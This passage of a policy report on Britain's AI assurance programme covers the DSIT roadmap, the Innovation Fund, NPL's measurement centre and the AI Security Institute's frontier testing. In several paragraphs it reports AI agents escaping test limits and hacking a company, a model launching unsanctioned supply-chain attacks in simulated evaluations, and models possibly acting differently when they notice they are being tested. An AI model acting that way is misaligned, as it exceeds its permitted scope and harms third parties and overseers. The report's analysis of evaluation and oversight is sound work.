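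A good argument for DSIT's choice to focus on professionals is that they can learn a new method faster than a committee can rewrite a standard. DSIT gives the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for different specialisms. It thought it was too early for a regulated profession and suggested that certification might begin with AI auditors, because auditing is relatively mature.

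A general qualification in AI auditing would help the buyer of a bias audit more than anyone worried about a frontier model. The Alan Turing Institute's research for DSIT found that auditors need to understand risk, law and particular sectors, and to judge a system's wider effects on society. Firms train their own auditors because outside courses are costly or of little practical use. Somebody who tests whether a model could help make a pathogen also needs to know microbiology and probably needs security clearance, neither of which a general qualification would provide.

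DSIT excluded the certification of AI products from the roadmap, though its plans would complement a product certification scheme "should a regime emerge". Even if all four actions succeed, Britain will have better-qualified assurers but no official mark to show that a model or product is safe.

### Transformative AI and the £11 million

Seven of the ten search terms, including *general-purpose*, *frontier*, *dangerous* and *catastrophic*, do not appear in the roadmap. The relevant passages use "transformative", "advanced" and "highly capable" instead, and nearly all of these passages concern innovation.

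DSIT says that transformative AI looks increasingly likely to arrive soon and will bring "novel and emerging risks", but it does not name any. These could be as serious as biological weapons or as minor as office software making poor purchases, and someone designing a test would need to know which.

DSIT's response is the Innovation Fund, which would pay for new ways to help "actors across the AI value chain" deal with risks from high-capability systems. The value chain is everyone involved in making and using AI, from training data suppliers and model developers to the companies that build products on the models and the businesses that use those products.

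The fund took the assurance programme in a new direction. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition DSIT ran in 2024, awarded just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The new fund was about twenty times larger and focused on the capabilities of future AI.

In its February 2024 guidance, DSIT left the risks of advanced AI to the Institute. In the 2025 roadmap, it wanted the assurance market itself to be ready for those risks. DSIT admitted that this would be hard, because outside firms often have little insight into how developers build their systems and so struggle to design tools for them.

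### What are "evaluations conducted by developers"?

To explain why the market needed help, DSIT wrote that the Institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and on "evaluations conducted by developers", and does not cover assurance for everyone else in the value chain.

The second half of that phrase is puzzling, because the Institute conducts evaluations itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. DSIT, as the Institute's parent department, knew about this work.

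There are at least three ways to read the phrase:

- **Literally:** the Institute examines the tests that developers run on their own models.
- **As a drafting slip:** DSIT meant evaluations *of* developers' models, or evaluations carried out *with* developers.
- **As a place in the value chain:** the Institute works at the developer's end, where companies train and test models, and leaves later stages to others.

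The literal reading is partly right. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Institute published technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. But the literal reading leaves out the Institute's own testing. The value-chain reading fits best with the rest of the sentence, where DSIT contrasts the Institute's work with assurance across the entire chain. It is also quite possible that the wording is a slip, which would lead to much the same division of work.

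The roadmap does not settle which reading is correct, which matters to a firm considering hiring biologists to test models. Taken literally, DSIT's sentence leaves independent testing of frontier models open to private assurers, because the Institute would only review developers' results. If DSIT meant that the Institute works at the developer stage, the firm would be competing with a government body that already does this work without charging a fee.

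### Risks and companies left to the market

The meaning of "security" is a little clearer. In a 2025 statement to the UK Parliament, the government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the Institute's concerns, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. All of these involve someone using AI to do harm.

DSIT gives no examples of what falls to the market, so the cases below are illustrations.

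| Situation | Within the Institute's focus, as DSIT describes it? | Who might pay a private assurer? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon | Yes | The developer, if it wants outside evidence |
| A chatbot built on a frontier model gives women worse financial advice | No | The bank that runs the chatbot |
| An AI agent (a system that acts on its user's behalf) makes costly payments by mistake | Probably not | The company that uses it, or an insurer |
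| A small firm retrains a freely available model, removes its safeguards and sells it | Unclear; this is a security risk, but the original developer is not involved | Probably nobody |
| Agents from many companies react to one another and disrupt an electricity market | Unclear | No single company |

The private assurance market is well suited to the bank's chatbot and the mistaken payments, because the company that would suffer from a failure can also pay for the check. It is much less suited to cases where the company has little reason to pay. A firm that sells a model without safeguards doesn't want to pay for an inspection, and a company with one agent in an electricity market would bear only a small part of the damage. Nobody may check risks like these if they also fall outside the Institute's focus.

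Loss of control is also hard to assign to either private assurers or the Institute. If an AI system escaped human control through its own actions, there might be no criminal or hostile state behind it, so the government's examples give little guidance. The Institute studies the problem, but the roadmap does not mention this work.

DSIT therefore does not divide the work by capability alone. A private assurer might examine a product that runs on the most powerful model in the world, as long as it is assessing how a hospital uses that product. The assurer would still need evidence about the underlying model, and the company that has this evidence may be on another continent.

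### How much does an assurer need to see?

DSIT lists five kinds of information that an assurer may need:

- requirements that define what the system is for and where its limits are;
- inputs, such as training data, and outputs, such as answers to questions;
- the algorithm that produces the model, and the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training sets);
- arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing the system;
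- documents about how the company manages it.

The roadmap also describes a range of access, from relevant documents to "white box" access to the system's inner workings. DSIT does not set out the steps in between, so the table fills them in, using the example of an assurer who wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

| Access | What the assurer can do | What the assurer could still miss |
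|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Check which tests the developer says it ran, and who approved the release | Tests that the developer never ran or reported badly |
| Use of the finished product | Ask for help with an attack and study the answers | Abilities that the product's safeguards hide |
| Use of the model without safeguards, with permission to train it further | Find out what a determined attacker might get from it | The reasons for its behaviour, and how it would behave with other tools |
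| White box | Examine the parameters and the activity inside the model | A good deal, because researchers can only partly interpret what they see |

DSIT's list does not include a version of the model without safeguards, although the government recommended in October 2023 that evaluators have access to one. The list suits a product with a known purpose better than a general-purpose model, because its first item is a statement of the system's intended functions and limits, which a general-purpose model lacks.

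Giving auditors more access to an AI system is not always better. An auditor checking a recruitment tool for bias can do a lot with its decisions and a set of test CVs, and has little need for its parameters. DSIT points out that a company that shares too much may put its own security and other people's privacy at risk. The danger is greater for a frontier model, because anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without its safeguards. So it makes sense to map what access each type of assurance requires before asking companies to provide it.

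DSIT suggests technical tools, transparency standards and government-backed guidelines as ways to improve access. It illustrates the technical tools with a pilot in which the Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined created secure enclaves for evaluating AI.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps programs and data hidden even from the people who run the machine. In a typical evaluation, the developer loads its model and the evaluator loads test questions. The computer runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides have agreed to share, which keeps the model's parameters secret from the evaluator and the questions secret from the developer. Keeping the questions secret is useful because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass, and because detailed questions about weapons may be hazardous in themselves.

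DSIT describes the pilot in one sentence and does not report how well it worked. None of the three participants it names is a commercial assurance firm, so the pilot does not show that an ordinary auditor could get the same arrangement. Enclaves also work best for tests that the evaluator can write in advance. A red teamer who changes tactics after each answer has to see the answers, which the developer would have to allow.

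Assurance depends above all on the developer agreeing to take part. DSIT promised only to "explore levers" for putting its future guidelines into practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that even the Institute relies on developers' goodwill. A private assurer has less to offer a developer in return for access, and a developer that is also its client can hire another assurer.

### From £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion

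In November 2024 DSIT said the assurance market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, in the roadmap, it gave a 2035 figure of £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much. DSIT does not mention the earlier figure in the roadmap or explain the increase.

Both forecasts start from a market of £1.01 billion in 2024, so the difference comes from the growth rate DSIT assumed. Growth of about 18.5% a year for 11 years gives £6.53 billion, and growth of about 30% a year gives £18.8 billion.

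The figures most likely differ because DSIT switched to an optimistic scenario, not because it discovered that the market was three times bigger. The lower figure roughly continued the recent trend. The higher one applies only if barriers to the widespread adoption of AI disappear, and DSIT's statement to Parliament put it at "as much as £18.8 billion".

In June 2026 techUK wrote that the AI assurance market could reach nearly £19 billion "if the right conditions are created". Its September event notice, *One year on* (2026), mentioned only the "potential", without the condition.

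The size of the current market is also uncertain. In the roadmap's foreword, DSIT counts over 524 companies in the market, but the introduction gives an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms and attributes it to the November 2024 research. DSIT may have defined the market more narrowly for the smaller number, but it does not give that definition.

Neither forecast is very useful for predicting how many people will test frontier models. The £18.8 billion figure depends on ordinary businesses adopting AI and paying for checks on it. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so the market could grow to that size without any more tests for dangerous capabilities.

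### What happened to the fund?

DSIT said the first round of the Innovation Fund would open for applications in spring 2026. Before then, it signed a contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. According to the contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the work is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from April 2026 to March 2030.

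ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund, and NPL calls it a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the £11 million, it takes about 95% of the money and leaves £500,000 for everyone else. With VAT, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the fund itself. The government may have added money, or the centre may pass some of its budget on to firms, but neither the notice nor NPL's announcement mentions either possibility.

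DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier. That is plausible, since Britain has only one national measurement institute. But the roadmap had led assurance firms to expect a fund they could apply to.

Officials and their partners continued to describe the fund as something in the future:

- **March 2026:** a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the government is "establishing" the fund.
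- **July 2026:** an entry in the OECD's policy database, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), says that the fund will support research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods. It does not list any awards.
- **September 2026:** techUK invites its members to discuss the fund's priorities "as it opens for applications".
- **November 2026:** NPL's programme for the centre's launch, NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, promises information on "future funding and support opportunities".

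By early December the government appeared to have published neither a call for applications nor a list of grants, and the fund's criteria were still broad. The *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* entry mentions solutions for highly capable AI that can grow and adapt, and a focus on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, which include life sciences, financial services and defence. The sector focus came from the DSIT statement to Parliament and is not in the roadmap. That focus could direct the money towards particular uses of AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and away from tests of general-purpose models, which are not tied to a sector.

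Assurance start-ups may have a better chance with the Sovereign AI Unit. The minister named it first when a peer asked in early 2026 how the government was supporting innovation in AI assurance and security. Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026) records that the unit had up to £500 million to support promising young companies. That is 45 times the size of the Innovation Fund, but assurance firms have to share it with every other kind of AI business.

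### What the Centre for AI Measurement will measure

On paper, the centre's work includes very capable AI. Under the DSIT contract, NPL is to research good practice, evaluation and performance measures "with a focus on highly capable AI systems". The contract does not define "highly capable". NPL is also to help create new testing tools, support firms that develop assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector.

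The performance targets are modest for £10.5 million, and NPL could meet all of them without testing a frontier model. They include at least three research outputs and three events a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total.

NPL can help with frontier testing because measurement scientists specialise in quantifying uncertainty. Suppose a tester makes 300 separate attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model, and the model refuses every time. Even if the attempts are a fair sample of what real attackers would try, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model with millions of users might fail quite often. The 1% figure does not apply if attackers have better methods than the tester. Requiring testers to report such limits would make it harder for anyone to claim that a model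 is safe because it refused 300 times.

So far, though, NPL seems more interested in AI that organisations already use. Its statement of principles, *Getting the measure of AI*, recommends shifting from measuring models to measuring their effects in the real world. This is good advice for a hospital using AI, but testers can't wait for the real-world effects of a biological weapon, so they have to test whether the model could help someone build one.

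The centre had barely begun by late 2026. In September it opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Responses were due by 9 October, and the official launch was planned for 10 November. NPL invited AI buyers, developers, assurers and regulators to describe what they could not currently test. Crick emphasises whether a system suits a particular setting, with its own data, ways of working and human oversight.

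The AI Security Institute does its own measurement work on frontier models. In July 2026, its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guidance from an international network of similar bodies. The network met in Seoul and discussed, among other things, the difficulty of evaluating AI agents. The Institute also presented its Engineering Playbook and other evaluation tools.

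NPL and the AI Security Institute have some contact. techUK names both as leaders of the roadmap's measurement work, and the NPL launch programme listed a deputy director of the Institute on a panel about the science behind AI assurance. It listed Advai, which has at least six entries in the government's portfolio, on another panel. Methods from frontier testing could reach private assurers through NPL, but it had not announced a project to do this.

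### The consortium

The professional side of the roadmap has moved a little faster. On 9 June 2026 the government launched a consortium, which Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes as a partnership with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. BCS chairs the consortium, and techUK runs its Industry Advisory Group.

BCS is an experienced choice, since techUK says it brings expertise in certification, but it also has an interest in the outcome because it had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. Besides these two bodies, techUK names only NPL and the Institute as having a role. DSIT had said that members would include professional bodies and organisations from the UK's quality infrastructure (the bodies responsible for standards, accreditation and measurement).

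The consortium has three tasks for its first year, which ends in June 2027: the voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information access. In September 2026 techUK reported that work on all three was under way, but apparently none had come out by early December. A scheme for certifying AI auditors would come later.

None of these tasks mentions frontier models. The access map could still affect them if the consortium decides what a developer should tell a company that builds on its model. A recruitment firm's auditor might then have a standard list of questions for OpenAI or Anthropic, although neither company would have to answer.

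### A roadmap from the previous government

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved the AI Security Institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. Other parts of DSIT went to the culture department and to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

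The Cabinet Office's announcement does not mention assurance. NPL invited a deputy director from the business department to give the government's speech at the launch, so the programme seems to have gone to that department. This official leads on AI adoption and AI sector growth, commercial aims the programme has had since 2021. But the roadmap could also count as AI strategy, which belongs to the Cabinet Office.

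GOV.UK now labels the DSIT roadmap as first published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The label does not mean the roadmap has been withdrawn. Labour is still in power, the consortium and the centre have continued, and the NPL launch programme included a video message from Kanishka Narayan, who was AI minister before and after the change of government. The new government appears to be delivering the plan without having formally adopted it.

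The reorganisation had a larger effect on the division of work. While DSIT oversaw both private assurance and the Institute, one Secretary of State could decide which should handle a risk. They now appear to fall under different departments. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported that experts were divided over the changes, which scattered technology policy across government. If an assurance firm and the Institute each assume the other is checking a risk, officials in two departments now have to notice the gap.

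## Does the AI Security Institute provide assurance of frontier models?

The AI Security Institute carries out much of the assurance process, but it does not certify models as safe or decide whether a company may release one. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release, and publishes some of its results. It cannot make a company provide a model for testing. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the Institute but no new powers.

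### What the Institute agreed to do

In the Institute's 2023 founding paper, DSIT gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Institute would evaluate advanced AI, carry out safety research, and help governments, companies and the public share information.

DSIT defined an evaluation as a way to understand a system's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, not as a pass/fail test. It said that evaluations would not aim to label any system "safe", and that the Institute would not determine regulation or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

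This caution is technically justified because, as DSIT accepted, evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work. CDEI had given a similar warning about certificates in 2021. The arrangement may also have suited ministers, since the Institute approves no models and so can't be blamed for a wrong approval, but DSIT did not give this as a reason.

DSIT gave two reasons for the state to test models. First, in 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced AI took place inside the companies that built it, and nobody outside could verify the results. Second, tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester needs to know how nerve agents are made to judge whether a model's advice on making one would work.

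DSIT also said that the Institute would complement assurance firms and not compete with them. This suggests that the government wanted to leave room for private testing of frontier models, a point the 2025 roadmap left unclear.

On its website, the AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. This mission leaves out the companies that buy AI, the main audience for the assurance documents, and the home page does not use the word "assurance". The Institute has over 100 technical staff. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and its chair recalled that DSIT had only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

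### What changed with the name

When ministers renamed the Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on serious risks with security implications and not on bias or freedom of speech. The table compares this with the four areas DSIT listed for evaluation in 2023.

| Area in the founding paper | After the change of name | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons | Kept, with a new team on criminal misuse | Simulated attacks on company networks |
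| Societal impacts, such as bias, manipulation and effects on democracy | Bias dropped | Experiments on how AI persuades people |
| System safety and security, including safeguards | Kept | Research on stronger safeguards |
| Loss of control | Kept, though ministers emphasised misuse | Tests of whether models attack targets without permission |

In 2023 DSIT expected the Institute to test models for biased outputs and discrimination, building on CDEI's work, but this is clearly no longer part of its role. Assurance firms still check for bias, but usually one product at a time.

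The meaning of "security" also changed. In the founding paper, DSIT used "AI security" to mean protecting AI from attackers, such as thieves who want to copy a model. In 2025 ministers used "security" mainly to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI.

Loss of control fits neither meaning well, but the Institute still works on it. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, who read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day. In the transcript that Byrne published, the Institute warns that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it calls this highly uncertain. It also reports that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. These warnings suggest that the Institute's concerns go beyond criminals and hostile states.

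### How the Institute gets its models

The Institute depends on companies' consent for access to their models. In 2023 leading developers had promised its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access, and DSIT said only that it would seek the same for the Institute. The promise had some effect. By early 2024 the Institute had tested a frontier model before its release, and it has since signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

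In September 2026 the arrangement broke down for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the Institute until American authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a senior US official explained the request by saying that the companies were American and that the policy covered every new frontier model. Kelly also reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the Institute.

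The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. By then, the models launched on 22 September had been out for nearly three weeks, so testing them could no longer inform the decision to release them.

The interruption may not have stopped every test. On 28 September the Institute published results from its pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, though it could have finished that testing before the White House made its request.

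The assurance documents assign frontier risks to the Institute without mentioning that a foreign government can interrupt its work. A private assurer would have the same problem, or a worse one, because a developer can refuse it access without offending a government.

Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose such incidents, or that they will act if the government thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

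The government has started to respond. On 13 October, Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government planned to change legislation and introduce new arrangements for responding to incidents. The inspection clause that Smith found in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could end the reliance on goodwill, at least formally. Enforcing it would be harder, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

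### What it tests, and at what stage

The Institute tests some models before release and others afterwards. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on these models.

The Institute may see an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, no earlier than the public does. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So when the Institute finds a dangerous capability in a closed model, an open-weight model with the same capability, and with safeguards that anyone can remove, may follow within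 about half a year.

The Institute also looks at trends across models, in its regular *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in separate estimates. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies a capability by nearly 3, and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by nearly 6, so a test result can go out of date much faster than an ordinary audit.

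Most of these tests measure what a model can do when asked. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers actions a model takes without being asked. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the target relies on. The Institute gave GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity exercise and checked whether it would attack targets outside the exercise.

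Other language models simulated the whole environment, so GPT-6 Astra could not harm anyone. The Institute turned off the filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This is useful evidence about loss of control, because real AI systems had recently done the same during tests. The results are less certain to predict behaviour on the real internet, since a model might act differently if it noticed that the targets were fake.

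### The five elements in a frontier evaluation

CDEI's 2021 roadmap took five elements of assurance from accountancy, and the Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to check against them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and suggested it was too dangerous for public release. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says the Institute received early access and had to find out whether Mythos was a step change in cyber capabilities and where the risk lay.

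The Institute used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

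| Element | In the Mythos evaluation | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Three parties | Anthropic is responsible and the Institute examines; governments, companies and the public may all use the result | Two of the three are clear |
| Subject | The model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Yes |
| Criteria | Clear rules for scoring each task, but no limit on how capable is too capable | Half |
| Evidence | Results from two kinds of test, with earlier models for comparison | Yes, within limits |
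| Conclusion | The model is a step up from earlier ones | A finding, but no verdict |

The main thing missing is a criterion for the model as a whole. Testers can say exactly whether a model completed step 14 of an attack, but the Institute set no score at which Mythos Preview would fail. If it had set a hypothetical limit of one full takeover in 20 attempts, it could have reported that Mythos Preview failed, because the model completed three takeovers in ten attempts.

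The Institute could test models against limits set by their developers. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But the companies would then be setting the standard for their own models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable, and it put the absence of defined harms and thresholds first on its list of gaps.

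The evidence is strong for one narrow question, but ten attempts is a small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even the low end should worry a company with a similar network, because an attacker who fails can try again. If attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success on each gives the attacker a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

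The journalist Quinn reported that the Institute found Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, but could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended ones, which is the most important question for a bank or power company.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports that both models found their own way into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the Institute calls its hardest range to date. The network had been through a security review and contains no planted way in.

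This improves the evidence, because the network is closer to one that a careful company might run. The criteria still have a gap, because the Institute reports that the models solved Zero Energy but not whether a model that can do so should be on sale. It also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards turned off, and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. A hospital that runs a chatbot on GPT-6.2 Astra therefore learns what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them.

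### Who relies on the result?

An audit opinion on company accounts is understood to be mainly for shareholders, but in 2023 DSIT expected the Institute to share its findings, as appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. Each of these groups would need something different from an evaluation, and few of them can ask for it.

The government benefits most from the Institute's work. Burnham used the Institute's letter to explain to MPs why he thought AI policy had to change, and said he had taken advice from the Institute in preparing for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Developers also benefit because, before releasing a model, they can fix the vulnerabilities the Institute finds.

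A company that builds products on a frontier model gets much less assurance. It can read the published results, and its security staff should take them seriously. But the Institute has not examined the company's product and is not accountable to the company if the results are wrong or out of date. The company's private auditor could include the Institute's evaluation in its evidence, but would still have to decide for itself whether the model is suitable.

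### Another £120 million

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October before the Budget, announced an additional £120 million for the Institute but did not give the period the money covers.

The new money is a large increase on any plausible schedule. DSIT's earlier research plans had set aside £60 million a year for the Institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. If the new money is spread evenly over those four years, the Institute will have £90 million a year, 50% more than in the earlier plans. By comparison, DSIT promised £11 million in total for the Innovation Fund in its 2025 assurance roadmap.

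The announcement did not change the Institute's remit or give it legal powers. HM Treasury said that the money would pay for research, testing new AI systems and "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated". The reference to standards is the most interesting part, because the Institute's evaluations lack agreed criteria. But in 2023 DSIT already wanted the Institute to support greater standardisation, so the reference may only restate that aim.

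The answer also depends on which kind of standard the government means. A standard for running tests might specify how many attempts to make and how to report uncertainty. Private firms could use it too, and results from different testers would be easier to compare. A standard for acceptable risk would specify what result is too dangerous. Anyone who wanted to pass or fail a model would need this second kind, and setting it would require a political decision, which spending £120 million on research does not replace.

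As part of the same package, the government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to help detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government tests, will support the lab with a share of up to £200 million in credits for using AI models. The lab is a separate project, and nothing suggests that the credits have affected any test. But a third party is supposed to have no interest in the outcome, so the government should explain how it keeps its testing independent of these contributions.

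### How well does the Institute fit the handover?

The Institute has done most of what the assurance documents assigned to it. DSIT said in its February 2024 guidance that the Institute was developing the means to identify the risks of advanced AI and would offer new tools. The Institute has since tested many frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, its open-source testing software. The 2025 roadmap describes the Institute's focus as security risks from advanced AI, which is roughly right.

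The AI Security Institute provides only part of what DSIT defines as assurance, though readers could easily assume it provides all of it because it appears in a guide to assurance. The Institute measures and communicates, and it evaluates in the sense of comparing one model with another, but it does not judge a model against a standard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe its current remit as that of a security research body, and think a larger role in assurance would need a deliberate political decision to widen that remit.

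Nobody in Britain has the job of saying publicly whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. The Institute declines to, private assurers rarely have the access they would need, and no law requires developers to ask either for an assessment. The Institute does not enforce any rules, including on whether a developer can release a model after a worrying evaluation.

Developers' use of their own models before release is another gap. The Commons committee wants controls on this internal use, which matters more now that companies use AI to build AI. A model could cause harm inside a company for months before it becomes a product that a customer's auditor could examine, and the Institute can examine it during that time only if the company allows it.

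Risks outside security are easier to overlook because they seem less dramatic. Suppose a widely used model tends to underestimate how ill women are when they describe chest pain. A hospital's assurer might find this fault in the hospital's own chatbot, and the hospital could switch to another model. Hundreds of other products would still have the fault, and most of their owners would not know. Before 2025 the Institute could have tested the model for this bias and told everyone. An assurance firm could run the same test, but few customers would have reason to pay for it.

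The Cabinet Office is now responsible for the Institute, and the business department seems to have the assurance programme. By early December 2026, neither department appeared to have taken on testing general-purpose models for bias. The House of Commons letter addresses Kanishka Narayan as AI minister in both departments, so one minister could assign this work.

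## Should private assurance and frontier testing be kept apart?

The government has good reasons to run the most sensitive tests of frontier models itself, such as those that involve weapons, but much weaker reasons to exclude private assurers from frontier testing altogether. Most of the alternatives to excluding them, though, depend on a legal right to examine models, which Britain does not have.

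### Why did the division come about?

None of the five assurance documents explains why the government built frontier testing separately from the assurance market. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

The simplest explanation is timing. CDEI began its assurance programme in 2020, three years before the Institute existed. In a 2023 evidence session, the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee suggested to the AI minister that the government had emphasised the opportunities of large language models in March, then moved towards safety and risk after setting up its taskforce. By then the assurance programme had its own staff and contacts. No official has given timing as the reason, so this is an inference. It fits the 2021 roadmap well but not the 2025 one, which DSIT wrote when the Institute was nearly two years old.

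The texts contain more evidence of the programme's commercial purpose. CDEI wanted a new industry within five years, and DSIT later measured success by the size of the market. This suggests that officials who wanted ordinary businesses to buy assurance had little reason to write about biological weapons.

However, a government that wants growth could just as well include frontier models. In *Assuring growth*, a paper for the Social Market Foundation, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) argued that Britain's main advantage in AI was its expertise in making advanced systems safe. Both were researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expected mandatory safety standards to create demand for assurance, much as emissions standards did for climate technology.

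Their market forecast is less convincing than their argument. It comes from Juniper Ventures, which expected global sales to rise from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. Sales would have to more than double every year for seven years. The forecast also covers products such as secure chips and watermarks for AI-generated images, so it is weak evidence of demand for audits.

A third explanation is that British regulation judges AI by its use. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) records evidence from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. He said the government's white paper focused on how people use AI, and that regulators had limited capacity to deal with problems that began with the developer. DSIT's assurance guidance likewise advises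 companies to match their checks to the risk of each use. But six days before publishing the guidance, ministers accepted that this approach could miss risks from highly capable general-purpose systems. The explanation therefore fits the early documents better than the later ones.

Finally, frontier testing needs access and secret information that most firms lack. DSIT made this point in the Institute's founding paper to argue for state testing, not for keeping private assurers out. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that the intelligence agencies also rely mainly on their own teams. They built these teams because they adopted AI early, when there were few outside assurers to hire. They still do most of the work themselves and use outside tools for a few specialised tasks.

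Private firms can do some of the testing that must be kept secret. Karner and colleagues describe how the defence company QinetiQ tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a long-term agreement. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite Gryphon Scientific, an American company that Deloitte bought, which worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The need for secrecy is a good reason to vet firms and control what they publish, but not to exclude them all.

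Of the four explanations, the commercial purpose best accounts for what the assurance documents leave out, while the need for access and secrecy best accounts for the government's decision to create a separate body.

### The case for keeping them apart

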